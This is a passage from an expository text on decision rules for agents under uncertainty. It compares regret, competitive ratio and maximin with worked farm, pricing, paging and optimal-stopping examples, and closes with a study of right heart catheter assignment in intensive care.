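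A single compromise rule achieves at least 92% of the best possible score on all three measures, but this figure depends on what the seller knows. If the seller knows only the lowest and highest amounts that buyers might pay, it drops to 58%, though none of the three specialised rules gets above 33% in that case. These results are about pricing, and a compromise may sacrifice more in other problems.

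### Low regret and a good ratio together

For agents that act repeatedly, researchers have asked whether one algorithm can guarantee both a good ratio and low regret. Most of them measure regret against the best fixed action in hindsight, such as the best single crop, but measure the ratio against the full oracle, which can change its action every round. The two scores therefore differ in comparator as well as arithmetic. Some control engineers use the same comparator for both. *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* (2022) contrasts controllers that minimise the difference between their cost and an all-knowing controller's cost with controllers that minimise the ratio of the two.

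"Low regret" here means total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. A fixed ratio above 1 allows the agent's loss to remain a multiple of the comparator's forever. *Best of Both Worlds in Online Control* (Goel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) says that regret gives the tighter bound, while the ratio uses the stronger baseline.

*A Tale of Two Metrics* (Andrew, Barman and colleagues, 2015) proved that in one kind of problem no algorithm can guarantee both. The agent repeatedly chooses a position and receives a penalty that depends on the position, plus a penalty for moving. Suppose there are two positions, and the right one alternates every round. The penalty is 10 per round in the wrong position, zero in the right one, and 1 for each move.

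By convention, an agent scored by ratio sees each round's costs before it moves, while an agent scored by regret moves first. Suppose there are two positions, one costing 0 and the other 10, that swap costs every round, and moving costs 1. An agent that always moves to the position that has just turned out to be right pays 1 per round under the ratio's convention, the same as the oracle. Under the regret convention, the same moves come one round late, so the agent pays 10 per round, ignoring the cost of moving. Staying put would have cost an average of 5, so its regret rises by 5 every round. If it stays put instead, it has no regret, but under the ratio's convention it pays five times as much as the oracle, and that multiple grows without limit as the cost of the wrong position rises.

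Andrew and colleagues attribute the incompatibility to the mismatched timing and to one comparator being fixed while the other changes. The incompatibility remains when both scores are differences, so using a ratio doesn't cause it.

Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, nevertheless achieved both guarantees. They combined an algorithm that has a known ratio with others that have low regret over particular stretches of time. The combined algorithm does at most slightly worse than the original, so it keeps the ratio. Its regret over any stretch grows roughly with the square root of the stretch's length. They applied this to paging, where a computer must decide which pages of memory to keep in a fast cache that holds *k* of them. The paging algorithm has a ratio of roughly 2 ln *k*, and over a long stretch it does nearly as well as the best fixed set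 of pages.

Most of what Andrew and colleagues proved does not apply here, because Daniely and Mansour let the agent see each cost before acting, for both scores. However, one of the impossibility theorems uses the same timing and appears to contradict Daniely and Mansour's result. Its proof divides time into segments and considers only agents whose regret is not negative in any segment. An agent that sees the costs first can do better than the best fixed action in some segments, which can offset its losses in others. The proof seems to leave out such agents, which would explain how Daniely and Mansour could succeed.

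Goel and colleagues reached a similar positive result for control systems whose next state depends linearly on the current state, the controller's input and an unpredictable disturbance. They showed that the policy with the best ratio is very close to a member of a family of simpler policies, and that existing algorithms already have low regret against the best member of that family. The extra loss per round from using those algorithms instead of the policy with the best ratio therefore shrinks towards zero. A compromise may be possible where no such result is available. For positions along a line, Andrew and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps regret low if its designer lets the ratio grow slowly with the length of the run.

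### A crop that nobody plants

The main objection to regret against an oracle is that it depends on the menu. Suppose a seed merchant offers the farm a fourth crop, beans, which yields 14 in an ordinary year and nothing in a wet or dry one. The oracle would now harvest 14 in an ordinary year instead of 6, so the regrets change:

| Crop | Wet year | Ordinary year | Dry year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
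| Millet | 16 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Maize | 10 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Rice | 0 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Beans | 20 | 0 | 4 | 20 |

Adding beans to the options changes the minimax regret choice from rice to maize, even though beans have the largest regret of any crop and the harvests from rice and maize stay the same.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and thought it very serious. If rice is the best of three crops, adding a fourth that isn't worth planting should not make maize better than rice.

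The effect also leaves the agent open to manipulation. A merchant who sells maize seed could get the agent to plant maize by adding beans to its list of options. Any ordinary-year bean yield between 13 and 26 would work, not only 14. Above 26, the agent plants the beans. This matters more for an agent that gets its options from other people, or makes them up as it goes, than for one with a fixed list.

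One reply is that the new crop changes what is at stake. If the developer must compensate the farmers for any shortfall from the best available crop, the new crop raises the largest possible bill for planting rice from 4 to 11, while the largest for maize stays at 10. Switching to maize is sensible for a developer who must pay that bill. It is much less convincing as advice to the farmers, because they eat only what they harvest.

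Defenders of regret can also point out that the alternatives are sensitive to things that seem just as irrelevant. If the government pays the farm 10 units in every dry year, whatever it planted, the worst result becomes 4 for millet, 6 for maize and 3 for rice. Maximin then switches from millet to maize because of a payment that the agent can't influence. The payment has no effect on minimax regret. Assuming equal odds avoids both problems, but the choice then depends on how finely someone divides the states. Chernoff's axioms led to equal odds, a result he disliked so much that he didn't publish it for several years.

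In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) lists eight properties that a good rule should have and notes that none of the common rules has all of them. An iterated form of minimax regret does, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions, and Nordbrock uses examples to show that those conditions are necessary. Menu dependence is therefore a drawback of using an oracle, but not a decisive reason to reject it. A developer can limit its effect by fixing the list of options before the agent computes any regrets, and by leaving out any option the agent could not carry out.

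The competitive ratio has the same weakness because it uses the same oracle. Adding beans does not change its choice of maize, but adding a crop that yielded 8 in a dry year and nothing otherwise would change it to millet. Maximin still selects millet when beans are available, because each crop's worst harvest depends only on that crop. Measuring against the farmers' habit of planting maize also gives the same answer as before, and would continue to do so until the farmers started planting beans.

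## Checking that a comparator can be matched and can tell good agents from bad

In the pricing market described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 32% of the oracle's profit. That is a poor score if a seller with the same information could have earned 80%, but an excellent one if no such seller could have earned more than 35%. Before grading an agent against a comparator, an auditor needs to know how the best possible agent with the same information would score, and how much lower a bad one would score.

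Hartline, Johnsen and Li (2020) judge comparators by two properties in *Benchmark Design and Prior-independent Optimization*. A comparator is normalised if, for every set of odds under consideration, it does at least as well on average as the best policy chosen with knowledge of those odds. Its resolution is the factor by which even the best agent falls short of it in the worst case. A resolution of 1 means some agent can match the comparator on every input. With a resolution of 10, even the best agent is guaranteed only a tenth of the comparator's result, so a low score may be weak evidence that an agent is bad.

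Normalisation makes a good score informative. An agent that always gets at least half as much as a normalised comparator also averages at least half as much as the best policy for the true odds, whatever those odds are. The farmers who always plant maize are not a normalised comparator, since at equal odds they harvest 2 units a year less than they would by planting rice. The weather oracle is normalised, and so is the best single crop in hindsight if the climate is stable. In a stable climate, a planner who knew the odds would plant the same crop every year, and the best crop in hindsight always yields at least as much as that one.

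### Grading a price-setter

Hartline and colleagues illustrate resolution with a seller of digital goods, which cost nothing to copy. The seller doesn't know what each buyer would pay. Two possible comparators, both normalised, are the revenue from charging each buyer the most they would pay and the highest revenue from charging everyone the same price.

A sensible pricing rule splits the buyers at random into two groups, finds the best price for each, and charges that price to the other group. A crude rule ignores the buyers and draws a price at random from the powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on).

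Suppose prices can go up to 1,024, so the crude rule draws from eleven prices. If 100 buyers would each pay 100, the sensible rule earns 10,000 and the crude rule averages about 1,155. Both comparators earn 10,000, so against either one the sensible rule has zero regret and the crude rule averages about 8,845.

Now suppose there are 1,024 buyers. Half would pay 1, a quarter would pay 2, an eighth would pay 4, and so on up to one buyer who would pay 512 and one who would pay 1,024. Their values add up to 6,144, but every price on the list earns exactly 1,024. For example, all 1,024 buyers buy at a price of 1, and only one buys at a price of 1,024. A seller who knew the best price would therefore score only 17% against the total of the buyers' values, the same as the crude rule.

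If values are whole numbers, the crude rule always averages at least 9% of that total. The sensible rule can guarantee at most 17%, and both guarantees shrink towards zero as the range of values widens. Measured against the best single price, the crude rule can still fall to 9%, but Hartline and colleagues note that the sensible rule stays within a constant factor of this comparator however wide the range. The best single price is the better comparator because it shows how much the sensible rule improves on the crude one.

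### The best comparator already contains the answer

If several comparators are normalised, the one with the smallest resolution seems the natural choice. Hartline and colleagues prove that finding this comparator is the same problem as finding the best policy for unknown odds.

Write *M*(*F*) for the average result of policy *M* when the odds are *F*, and OPT(*F*) for the average result of the best policy that knows *F*. The best policy for unknown odds achieves

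β = min over policies *M* of max over odds *F* of OPT(*F*)/*M*(*F*).

Multiplying that policy's result on every input by β gives a normalised comparator, because the policy never averages less than OPT(*F*)/β. The policy falls short of this comparator by a factor of exactly β on every input, so the comparator's resolution is at most β. No normalised comparator can have a lower resolution. If one had a resolution of γ, some agent would come within a factor of γ of it on every input, and therefore within a factor of γ of the best policy for any odds, so γ can't be smaller than β.

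Suppose the farm's agronomists agree only that the chance of a wet year is at most 10%, and the agent must name one crop. A planner who knew the odds could average at most 6.4 units, by planting maize when the chances are 10% wet and 90% ordinary. Millet always yields 4 units, so it always gets at least 62.5% of that planner's average. Maize can get as little as 25%, and rice can get nothing. Millet is therefore the best choice, β is 1.6, and the best comparator is a harvest of 6.4 units whatever the weather.

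| Crop | Worst score against the weather oracle | Worst score against a flat 6.4 units |
|---|---|---|
| Millet | 20% | 62.5% |
| Maize | 25% | 16% |
| Rice | 0% | 0% |

The flat harvest separates the crops much more clearly than the oracle does, and it ranks millet first. But nobody could have known that 6.4 was the right comparator without first working out that the agent should plant millet. An auditor therefore can't use a neutral comparator to discover the best policy. Either someone solves the decision problem first, or the auditor chooses a comparator for some other reason and should state that reason.

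The comparator with the smallest resolution can also reward a fragile agent. Suppose an agent follows one of two advisers in each of 100 rounds and then sees how both did. If each adviser is right with a fixed but unknown probability, the best policy is to follow whoever has the better record so far, and by the theorem this policy also defines the comparator with the smallest resolution. But suppose the advisers take turns being right. In odd rounds their records are tied, so the agent guesses and is right half the time. In even rounds it follows the adviser who was right in the previous round, and that adviser is now wrong. The agent is right in 25 rounds on average, while sticking with either adviser would have made it right in 50.

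Standard algorithms designed for low regret against the best single adviser in hindsight avoid this, because their regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Here, the looser hindsight comparator leads to a more robust agent. Hartline and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming of their framework and leave open how to choose a comparator that gives such protection.

### A perfect agent that scores 50%

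A comparator can be poor at telling good agents from bad even in a tiny problem. *Combinatorial Philosopher Inequalities* (Sun, Tang and Wang, 2025) describes the standard example. An agent receives an offer of 1 and must accept or refuse it before seeing a second offer, which is 1/δ with a small probability δ and otherwise 0.

If δ is 1%, the second offer is 100 one time in a hundred. Accepting the first offer gives 1, and waiting gives 0.01 × 100 = 1 on average, so no rule can average more than 1. A prophet, who sees both offers in advance, takes the 100 when it comes and the 1 when it doesn't, which averages 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. A perfect agent therefore averages just over 50% of what the prophet gets, and all of its regret against the prophet is unavoidable.

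If the second offer is instead a certain 2 and the agent knows this, taking the first offer still scores 50% against the prophet, but now it wastes half the available money. Comparison with the prophet therefore gives a perfect agent in the earlier example the same score as a foolish agent in this one.

When the offers are independent and the agent knows the distribution of each, it can always average at least half of what the prophet gets on average. Mathematicians call such guarantees prophet inequalities. If the offers also all come from the same distribution, the best guarantee rises to about 74.5%.

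The alternative comparator is the philosopher, the best policy without foresight but with unlimited time to think. *New Philosopher Inequalities for Online Bayesian Matching, via Pivotal Sampling* (Braverman, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. The philosopher has the same information as the agent, so it knows the odds, like the climate oracle on the farm, only if the agent does. Otherwise it also has to learn about them from the offers. In the two problems above, the philosopher averages 1 and 2, so the perfect agent scores 100% and the foolish one 50%.

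The philosopher's unlimited thinking time is a real advantage. Braverman and colleagues study a seller who must immediately assign each arriving buyer to one of several items. Their algorithm guarantees 67.8% of the philosopher's result, whereas no algorithm can guarantee more than 50% of the prophet's. But they show that coming arbitrarily close to the philosopher in this problem is PSPACE-hard, so under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can do it. An auditor may therefore be unable to compute what a perfect agent would have earned.

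### Offers from a hidden world

AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimal Stopping*, compare the two benchmarks when the agent doesn't know which of *K* possible worlds generates its sequence of *n* offers. The agent does know the prior probability of each world and the distribution of offers in each. It sees the offers one at a time and can accept only one.

One of their examples, with numbers filled in, has two worlds and three offers. The common world has a probability of 99.99%, and each offer in it has a 1% chance of being 100 and is otherwise 0. In the rare world, each offer has a 99% chance of being 100 and a 1% chance of being a million.

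A first offer of 0 proves the agent is in the common world, so it should accept the next 100 it sees. A first offer of 100 raises the probability of the rare world from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The agent should then refuse it, because the chance of a million among the next two offers is now worth about 195. An agent that ignores earlier offers can't tell these two cases apart.

| Policy | Average result | Score against the prophet | Score against the philosopher |
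|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 5.95 | 100% | 120% |
| Philosopher | 4.96 | 83% | 100% |
| Best policy that ignores earlier offers | 3.99 | 67% | 80% |

The gap between a perfect agent and one that doesn't learn can be much larger than this. AmaniHamedani and colleagues construct cases in which the agent that doesn't learn gets an arbitrarily small share of the philosopher's result.

They then work out what an agent can guarantee in general, which depends on how the offers arise within each world. Here *e* is about 2.718, so 1/*e* is about 37%, and *c* and *c*′ are fixed constants.

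| Offers within each world | Best guarantee against the prophet | Best guarantee against the philosopher |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, all from one distribution | Between 1/*e* + *c*/*K*² and 1/*e* + *c*′/√*K* | As close to 100% as desired |
| Independent, from distributions that change over time | Between 1/(2*K*) and 1/*K* | As close to 100% as desired |
| Possibly correlated | 1/*n* | As close to 100% as desired |

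With ten worlds and changing distributions, no algorithm can guarantee more than 10% of the prophet's result. An agent can guarantee 5% by finding the world that contributes most to the prophet's average and acting as if it were the true one. When the offers come from one distribution, the guarantee against the prophet falls towards 1/*e* as the number of worlds grows, which is what an agent can guarantee when it knows nothing about the distribution.

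The difficult case behind this limit uses a series of possible worlds. Each world allows the same offers as the one before it, plus a rare offer that is vastly larger. Nearly all of the prophet's average comes from catching the largest offer the true world allows. An agent that sees a record offer can't tell whether it is the largest or whether a far larger one is still possible. The earlier offers barely help, so the agent does little better than if it knew only how each offer ranked against those before it.

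The guarantee against the philosopher comes from repeatedly improving a simple policy. Suppose a policy guarantees a fraction α of the prophet's result. With probability 1/(1 + ln(1/α)), the new agent follows this policy. Otherwise it draws a random cutoff between α and 1, and accepts the first offer that is at least that fraction of the prophet's expected result, given the offers so far. The cutoff is for runs in which some offer comes close to the prophet's expected result, and the old policy is for the rest.

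The new agent guarantees 1/(1 + ln(1/α)) of the philosopher's result, where α is the fraction guaranteed before the step. Starting from 1/*e* (about 37%), one step gives 50%, and further steps give 59%, 66% and 70%. Each step also replaces the prophet's result with a lower ceiling that no policy without foresight can exceed on average. Even when nobody can compute the philosopher's result exactly, an auditor can use the agent's result and the ceiling as lower and upper bounds on it.

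AmaniHamedani and colleagues call the method efficient because its running time grows as a polynomial, or only slightly faster, in the size of the problem. But the proven bound on the running time rises steeply as the allowed shortfall ε shrinks. It contains the factor (1/ε)^(1/ε²), which is 10^100 for a shortfall of 10%. The actual time may be far shorter, but the result shows what is possible in principle and doesn't yet give auditors a practical tool.

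The larger obstacle under deep uncertainty is again the prior. An auditor who rules out the rare world will expect a perfect agent to accept a first offer of 100, and will mark down an agent that refuses. Allowing every possible prior over an unlimited number of worlds does not help either, because the guarantee against the prophet is then 1/*e*, the same as for an unknown distribution.

A comparator that knows the odds can avoid the need for a prior over them. *Prior-Independent and Subgame Optimal Online Algorithms*, by Hartline, Johnsen and Shah, uses one for a version of ski rental in which the agent pays rent only on good days and knows the length of the season but not the chance of good weather. The comparator knows that chance but not the weather on any particular day. In a nine-day season with even odds of good weather and a purchase price of 4, it pays 3.88 on average, against 3.63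 for an oracle. The agent's guarantee covers every possible chance of good weather, so nobody has to say which chances are likely. Its worst-case cost ratio against this comparator is also better than the best possible against an oracle. The guarantee assumes that each day is an independent draw with the same chance of good weather, which is often untrue of real weather.

### Comparing two agents directly

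Someone who only needs to choose between two agents may not need an oracle. *Relative Worst-Order Analysis* (Boyar, Favrholdt and Larsen, 2018) surveys a method that compares algorithms with each other. It gives both algorithms the same collection of requests, each in the worst possible order for that algorithm, and compares the two totals.

One example is paging, again with a cache that holds *k* pages. One algorithm removes the page that has gone unused for longest. Another empties the whole cache whenever it is full and a new page is needed. The second algorithm never fetches fewer pages from slow memory than the first, and usually fetches more, yet both have a competitive ratio of *k*.

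Suppose the cache holds three pages, and the requests are for pages 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, repeated 100 times. The algorithm that empties the cache fetches a page on all 600 requests. The other algorithm makes 202 fetches in this order and 402 when the same requests come in its worst order. The method therefore ranks the second algorithm first, by a factor of about 1.5. For long sequences, the exact factor is 2*k*/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of pages the cache holds.

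The competitive ratio can even rank the better algorithm lower. Retrospective LRU has a ratio of *k* + 1, slightly worse than standard LRU's *k*, but it made slightly fewer fetches in experiments, and relative worst-order analysis ranks it higher. For lists that a program searches from the front, the transpose rule and sorting items by request frequency both have ratios that grow with the length of the list. In experiments, however, sorting by frequency works about as well as move-to-front, and relative worst-order analysis rates those two as equal and transpose as far worse.

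A direct comparison doesn't show whether either agent is good. It may also fail to rank them, if one agent does better on its worst ordering of some collections of requests and the other does better on its worst ordering of others. Reordering the inputs makes sense only if they could plausibly have arrived in a different order. Direct methods can also disagree. Boyar and colleagues describe a small problem in which another method, bijective analysis, ranks a greedy algorithm above its rival even though the greedy algorithm can do worse by an unlimited factor.

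### Close to the best but below the average

An agent can have low regret against a demanding comparator and still do worse than a very simple one. In the example of the two advisers who take turns being right, an agent that bets half its stake on each adviser earns 50 units over 100 rounds, while the agent that follows the adviser with the better record averages 25.

Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2007) show in *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average* that this problem also affects much better algorithms. They study an agent that divides its bets among several experts over *T* rounds, and measure its regret against both the best expert and the average of all of them. If an algorithm's regret against the best expert grows no faster than √*T*, its worst-case regret against the average grows at least as fast as √*T*. For a wide class of standard algorithms, the product of the two regrets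 grows at least as fast as *T*.

Over 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, an algorithm of this kind with a regret of 100 against the best expert also has a regret of 100 against the average. To lower its regret against the average to 1, it would have to accept a regret of about 10,000 against the best expert, which is no guarantee. This happens because the algorithm must shift weight quickly towards whichever expert is ahead, and it loses reward when the lead reverses.

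Even-Dar and colleagues also give an algorithm that largely avoids the trade-off. It shifts its bets cautiously at first and more aggressively as the gap between experts grows. Its regret against the best expert is at most proportional to √*T* log *T*, and its regret against any one fixed mixture of experts, such as the average, stays below a constant however long it runs. The extra log *T* factor seems a small sacrifice for never falling far behind an even split, but a developer who measured only regret against the best expert would have no reason to accept it.

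### Testing a proposed comparator

These checks take little work on a simplified version of the task that someone can solve exactly:

1. List the states, the agent's options and what the agent will know. If people agree on any limits to the odds, write those down too.
2. For a range of odds within those limits, compare the comparator's average result with that of the best policy that knows the odds. If the comparator does worse anywhere, matching it doesn't show that an agent is good, though falling below it may still show that an agent is bad.
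3. Score the best equally informed policy against the comparator, and set no pass mark above that score. In the example with two worlds and three offers, a pass mark of 85% against the prophet would fail a perfect agent.
4. Score a deliberately poor agent, such as one that chooses at random or ignores what it has seen. If it scores nearly as well as the best policy, look for a tighter comparator.
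5. Score the agent against something very simple as well, such as an even split among the options.
6. Repeat the scoring with other odds that informed people find plausible. If the ranking of the agents changes, report the ranking for each set of odds instead of a single score.

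## How the comparator makes an agent more or less cautious

If an agent has one set of odds and wants the highest average result, the comparator can't change what it does, as the farm example showed, because nothing the agent does changes the comparator's average. (The exception is a comparator whose result depends on the agent's own choices, like the oracle in the pricing market.)

The comparator starts to matter when the agent guards against a worst case. The agent then looks for the state where it falls furthest short of the comparator, and a comparator whose results vary between states affects which state that is. On the farm, measuring against an oracle makes the wet year important, because the oracle would harvest 20 units that year and only 4 or 6 in the others.

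If the comparator gets the same result in every state, an agent that minimizes its worst shortfall against it still makes the same choice as under maximin. Suppose millet is the comparator and yields 4 units in any weather. Maize can fall short of millet by 3 and rice by 4, so the agent plants millet, as it would under maximin. Subtracting 4 from every harvest can't change which crop has the best worst case. Such comparators are common because people often know quite precisely what their current practice achieves.

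### The pull of the baseline

Copying the baseline gives a shortfall of zero in every state, so its worst-case shortfall is zero. Another action can match that only if it is at least as good as the baseline in every listed state, and can improve on it only if it is better than the baseline in all of them.

Suppose a new maize seed yields 11 units in a wet year, 7 in an ordinary year and 0.9 in a dry year, while the farmers' usual seed yields 10, 6 and 1. The new seed yields 1 unit more in wet and ordinary years but 0.1 less in dry years. An agent that minimises its worst shortfall against the usual seed would keep that seed because of the dry-year loss. It would switch if the new seed yielded 1.1 in a dry year. Considering more kinds of year can only make the agent more likely to keep the usual seed, since the new seed might do worse in any of them.

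An agent that acts in many different situations has more options, because it can copy the baseline in some of them and depart from it in others. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) studies a company that has long used one strategy, the baseline, and has built a model from its records. For each situation and action, the company also has a limit on how far the model's probabilities could be from the true ones. Every model within those limits counts as a possible state. The agent looks for the policy whose smallest gain over the baseline, across all of these states, is largest. It can make changes that are sure to help where the model is accurate, and it keeps to the company's strategy elsewhere.

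The agent has to compare the two policies under the same state of the world. The usual, stricter test accepts a new policy only if its worst possible result is better than the baseline's best. In one of the paper's examples, both policies take the same action in an uncertain part of the problem, which yields either −10 or 10, and the new policy earns 1 more elsewhere. The baseline therefore earns −10 or 10, and the new policy −9 or 11. The new policy is better by 1 in either case, but the usual test rejects it because −9 is less than 10. The test would also reject a policy identical to the baseline, because −10 is less than 10.

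Randomising can help too. Suppose the baseline earns 2 in one state and 1 in another. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and a second earns 2 and 2. Each gains 1 over the baseline in one state and nothing in the other, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing between them by coin toss gains 0.5 on average in both states.

Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP. Their practical method assumes that the model is exactly right about the baseline's own actions. This is often nearly true, because the records usually come from running the baseline. Under this assumption, the baseline's result is the same in every state, so the problem becomes maximin, which a computer can solve quickly. But the guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline then depends on the assumption.

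The method was tested on a simulated website and a simulated battery that buys and sells electricity. On the website, an agent that simply trusted the model could do much worse than the baseline when data were scarce. The new method reliably improved on the baseline, and its lead over the other methods was large when data were scarce. It also did best in most of the battery tests, though those results were averaged over only five runs.

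An exact solution's regret against the best possible policy is no larger than the baseline's. That is reassuring if the baseline is good, but with a bad baseline and little data, the agent may stay close to a bad policy for a long time.

### Dividing cases between an old practice and a new one

Many decisions cover lots of similar cases, so the agent can try an innovation on some of them. Suppose the innovation could be up to 6 units per case better than the old practice or up to 2 units worse, and nobody knows the odds. Let *d* be the share of cases that get the innovation.

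If the innovation is 6 better, an oracle would use it everywhere, and the agent loses 6 on each case it left with the old practice. Its regret is 6(1 − *d*) per case. If the innovation is 2 worse, an oracle would never use it, and the agent's regret is 2*d*. Raising *d* lowers the first figure and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

6(1 − *d*) = 2*d*, which gives *d* = 6/8 = 75%.

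The largest regret is then 1.5 per case, compared with 6 if the agent kept the old practice everywhere and 2 if it used the innovation everywhere. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) gives the general rule that the innovation's share equals its largest possible advantage divided by the sum of that advantage and the old practice's.

The share can also be a probability. An agent deciding a single case could use the innovation with a probability of 75%, and its average regret would be at most 1.5, but its actual regret could still be 6. Dividing many cases between the two practices limits the actual total loss, and it also produces evidence about which practice works better.

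If the baseline is the old practice, the agent's worst shortfall is 2*d*, so it never uses the innovation. If the baseline is to use the innovation everywhere, the worst shortfall is 6(1 − *d*), so the agent always uses it. If the baseline is an oracle, the agent mixes the old practice and the innovation.

Maximin depends instead on the worst result of each practice. The table shows two situations in which the innovation may be up to 6 better or 2 worse. In the second situation, the results of the two practices can occur in any combination.

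| What the agent guards against | Share for the innovation if the old practice always yields 10 and the innovation yields 8 to 16 | Share if the old practice yields 4 to 7 and the innovation yields 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling short of the old practice | 0% | 0% |
| A bad result (maximin) | 0% | 100% |
| Falling short of an oracle | 75% | 75% |
| Falling short of the innovation | 100% | 100% |

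In the first situation, maximin keeps the old practice because its worst result is 10 and the innovation's is 8. In the second, it switches completely, because 5 is better than 4. (When the two worst results can't occur in the same state, maximin may also divide the cases. If each practice yields 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and they succeed in different states, an even split guarantees 0.5.)

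The second column also shows that a baseline can make an agent more cautious than maximin does. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens when choosing whom to treat. Maximin compares the worst result with treatment to the worst result without it. A rule that guards against doing worse than "treat nobody" compares the worst result with treatment to the best result without it, which is a much harder test to pass.

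D'Adamo (2023) points out in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* that using "treat nobody" as the comparator produces a very pessimistic rule, although it can look neutral to someone who doesn't want to assume that a treatment works. In data on a subsidised job-training programme in the United States, both this rule and maximin trained nobody.

### Catheters in intensive care

The most detailed comparison of these rules on real data comes from medicine. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) examines when a doctor should use a treatment if they consider causing a patient's death worse than failing to prevent one.

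For any treatment, there are four types of patient: those who would live either way, those who would die either way, those the treatment saves, and those it kills. Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without the treatment, so even an enormous trial can't show how many patients are of each type.

Suppose 50% of a group survive without the treatment and 60% survive with it. Perhaps the treatment saves 10% and kills nobody. It could also save 50% and kill 40%. Both possibilities fit the survival rates, as does anything in between. Now count each life saved as a gain of 1 and each death caused as a loss of *w*. Since the share saved is always 0.10 more than the share killed, the value of treating the group, per patient, is

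0.10 + (1 − *w*) × (share killed).

If *w* is 1, the unknown share disappears and the value is exactly 0.10. The doctor then knows the expected value of treatment, so the comparator can't matter. For any other *w*, the value is only known to lie within a range, and the comparator can decide the matter:

| Weight on a death caused | Value of treating | Compared with "never treat" | Compared with an oracle | Compared with "always treat" |
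|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| 1.4 | −0.06 to 0.10 | Don't treat | Treat | Treat |
| 2 | −0.30 to 0.10 | Don't treat | Don't treat | Treat |

A doctor who guards against doing worse than "never treat" looks only at the bottom of the range, and treats if it is at least zero. If the comparator is "always treat", only the top matters. If it is an oracle, which knows how many patients of each type are in the group, both ends matter. At a weight of 1.4, treating could do worse than the oracle by 0.06 and not treating could do worse by 0.10, so the doctor treats. This rule amounts to treating when the midpoint of the range is above zero.

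When *w* is more than 1, the three rules differ only in how much the treatment has to reduce deaths. Against "never treat", the group's death rate without treatment must be at least *w* times its death rate with treatment. Against an oracle, the required multiple is halfway between 1 and *w*, and against "always treat" it is 1. In the example, the death rates are 50% and 40%, a multiple of 1.25, so the first rule stops treating when *w* passes 1.25 and the second when it passes 1.5. (If the two survival rates add up to less than 100%, the same multiples apply to survival instead. The survival rate with treatment must be at least that many times the rate without it.)

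When *w* is less than 1, the pattern reverses. A doctor compared with "never treat" decides only by whether treatment raises the survival rate. A doctor compared with "always treat" may use a treatment that lowers it, because the lives it might save count for more than the deaths it might cause. A doctor compared with the oracle again falls somewhere in between.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied these rules to right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors pass a tube into the artery leading to the lungs. The data cover 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had the procedure. On average, it seems to raise deaths within 30 days, by an estimated 4.5 percentage points (standard error 1.2), but it can also lead to treatment that saves a patient's life.

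The first set of rules used each patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and whether the patient had an order not to resuscitate. A rule could set different survival cut-offs for patients with and without such an order, and it assigned the catheter to everyone below their cut-off. With equal weights, the best rule assigned it only to patients without an order whose chance of survival was below 50%.

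The researchers then varied the weight on a death caused from 0.5 to 2, using "always treat" as the comparator when the weight was low and "never treat" when it was high. At low weights, almost every patient without an order got the catheter, and so did most patients with an order, even though it appeared to reduce their chances of survival. As the weight rose above 1, fewer patients got the catheter, until none did. With an oracle as the comparator, the cut-offs moved in the same direction but less. No patient with an order got the catheter even at a weight of 0.5, and some patients with a low chance of survival still got it at a weight of 2.

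The same happened with decision trees that could use ten clinical measurements. For these, Ben-Michael and colleagues also worked out how many patients each rule could fail in the worst case that the data allow:

| Who gets the catheter | Patients it would have saved who don't get it | Patients it kills | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | Up to 25% | Almost none | In between |
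| Those chosen with equal weights | Up to about 18% | Up to 6% | Fewest |
| Almost everybody | Almost none | Up to 30% | Most |

The percentages are shares of all patients. They are upper limits, so the true figures may be far lower. The last column, which is an estimate, shows that more patients would be expected to die under the most cautious rule, which gives almost nobody the catheter, than under the rule with equal weights. Someone who chooses "never treat" as the comparator and puts a high weight on causing death accepts those extra deaths to limit the number that the doctors cause.

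Measuring regret against the oracle gives less extreme rules because the oracle never withholds a treatment that would save a patient or gives one that would kill, so the agent is penalised for either mistake. An agent measured against "never treat" isn't penalised for withholding a treatment that would have saved a patient, because "never treat" withholds it too. An agent measured against "always treat" isn't penalised for giving a treatment that kills a patient, because "always treat" gives it too.

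A constant comparator has a practical advantage. When the comparator is "never treat" or "always treat", choosing a weight on harm is closely related to setting a limit on the share of patients harmed and then minimising the share left unhelped. Hospital managers may find it easier to agree on such a limit than on how many lives saved make up for one death caused. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the rule based on an oracle can't be rewritten this way. That rule is also harder to learn from data, because it requires three or four intermediate estimates instead of one.

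All these results assume that the records include everything that affected both a doctor's decision to use the catheter and the patient's survival. Doctors chose who got it, so the assumption may be false. The data also come from a study published in 1996, and the results shouldn't be read as advice about the procedure today. They still show convincingly that the comparator changes who gets treated.

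### Whether an oracle makes an agent less cautious

Researchers often recommend minimax regret because they consider maximin too cautious. The catheter study fits that view, as does Lan's finding that maximin usually gives the most cautious decisions of the common worst-case rules. Maximin is especially cautious when the old practice has a known result, because it then rejects any innovation that might be even slightly worse, however much better it might be. An agent that uses minimax regret always gives the innovation some of the cases, as long as it can divide them between the two practices.

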